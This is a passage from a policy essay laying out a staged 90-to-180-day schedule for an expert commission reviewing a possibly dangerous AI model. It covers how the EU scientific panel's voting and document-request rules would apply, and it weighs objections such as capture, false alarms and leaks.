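| 60 | Agencies, outside reviewers and the company receive the draft | They can report errors and impossible tasks before the vote |
| 76 | Testers repeat the main test on the newest systems available | Two weeks before the report |
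| 80 | Vote, with day 85 in reserve | The cloning commission had no spare date |
| 90 | Final advice | 0.4 to 0.7 of a doubling since day 0 |
| 104 | The hold ends unless a regulator has replaced it | Officials have had two weeks to decide |
| 180 | The convener answers every recommendation; testers repeat the test; the advice expires or the panel renews it | Up to 1.5 doublings since day 0 |

In the provisional page on day 14, members might say they are confident that the model can attack a network like the simulated one, but not confident that real utilities are as weak. They would advise keeping the hold and name the evidence that could end it early, such as the model repeatedly failing against a network with alert defenders.

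The test on day 76 could change the report most. If it shows that a rival's model can now do the same thing, a recommendation aimed at one company is obsolete, and members have four days to rewrite it as a rule for any system with that ability. If the rival has published its weights, members should drop the hold and concentrate on the utilities. Because four days is so little time, the day 60 draft should already contain both versions.

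### The same case under the EU panel's rules

The EU's scientific panel could follow parts of this schedule now. It has two routes, and members can use both at once.

To get documents from the company, the panel needs a lead member, whom the European Commission or its secretariat appoints. If this happens by day 3 and 20 of the 60 members authorise the request by day 7, the AI Office has until day 21 to decide. If the company then gets two weeks to reply, its documents arrive on day 35, three weeks after the provisional advice but ten days before evidence closes. But if the office asks for more detail on day 21 and receives it on day 24, a new two-week period begins, so the decision may come on day 38 and the documents on day 52, a week after evidence closes.

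A qualified alert does not require secret documents, so it could be ready sooner. If 31 members vote for it on day 14, the AI Office must decide by day 28, or by day 45 if it makes the same late query. Either way, the office could act well before day 90. But no hold would be in place on day 4, and the Act's research exemption might protect an unreleased model altogether.

The alert needs a majority of all 60 members, not just of those voting, so absences and conflicts of interest make it harder to reach. If 15 members are travelling or silent and five have a conflict of interest, 31 of the remaining 40 must agree, or 78 per cent. Ten cautious members could then block the alert.

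The panel can fix some of this without new legislation. Its rules of procedure are already required to cover written voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The panel should settle early whether silence can count towards the 31. It could also ask the Commission to name lead members for cyberattacks, biology and loss of control before anything happens, and agree with the AI Office on a checklist for a complete request. The day 30 hearing needs only three members to ask for it and the chair to agree. Faster decisions by the office and an automatic hold would require changes to the law.

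### Objections

The most likely failure is capture, in which the people under review come to control the commission's conclusions. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes barring anyone with a current job or significant income from industry or government from the main expert committee. Companies would have a separate advisory council, and each working group could include at most three experts with industry ties. This is a good rule for voting members, but it would exclude the officials proposed above, who know how to run an emergency. Excluding officials whose agency regulates or buys the model would remove the worst conflict of interest.

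Governments can capture a panel too. Morse and colleagues proposed letting a council of 40 states amend the annual report by a two-thirds vote, to win political support. That might suit a yearly survey, but it would be a mistake in a 90-day review, where a few governments may be protecting their own companies. Their better idea for emergencies was to let each working group publish short reports as preliminary drafts as soon as it approves them. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that scientific assessment keeps its credibility when another body regulates. They cite the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has advised since 1955 without setting standards. A rapid commission can keep the two roles separate by recommending a hold and leaving a regulator to order it.

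False alarms are certain. Tests can mislead in both directions, and a company may enjoy the publicity of a dangerous-sounding model. Bengio and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. The staged schedule limits the harm from an early mistake. Suppose a year brings ten alarms, and eight end at the 72-hour check and one more on day 14. The nine false alarms would take 38 days of the on-call members' time and delay one model by ten days. Most governments would accept that. The larger problem is that officials may start to ignore the alarms, so the commission should publish how many it closed and why.

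Some critics will say that a commission is for show and delays real law. They have a point, since politicians do appoint panels to relieve pressure, and most AI risk management is still voluntary. Critics of the UN panel's brief also argued that ordinary liability would do more good. The commission's charge should therefore state that its review does not suspend any bill, lawsuit or enforcement action. California's experience suggests that a panel can help a law advance when a sponsor is waiting for its findings. Still, the objection fully applies to a commission with no legal right to evidence. If a government creates the panel but postpones the law that gives it access to evidence, its reports will cover only what companies agree to show.

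Companies worry most about leaks, and some leaks could harm people outside the company. A leaked method for attacking water systems, for example, could hurt a city. Reviewers should work on the company's machines, take away notes but no files, and keep attack details out of drafts. The EU's limit of about three readers reduces the risk of leaks but leaves most voting members relying on their colleagues. Five or six readers, including at least one sceptic, would be better for a vote this important. Each extra reader adds some risk, so before any review starts, the plan should also name the person who will warn the exposed utilities if the details get out.
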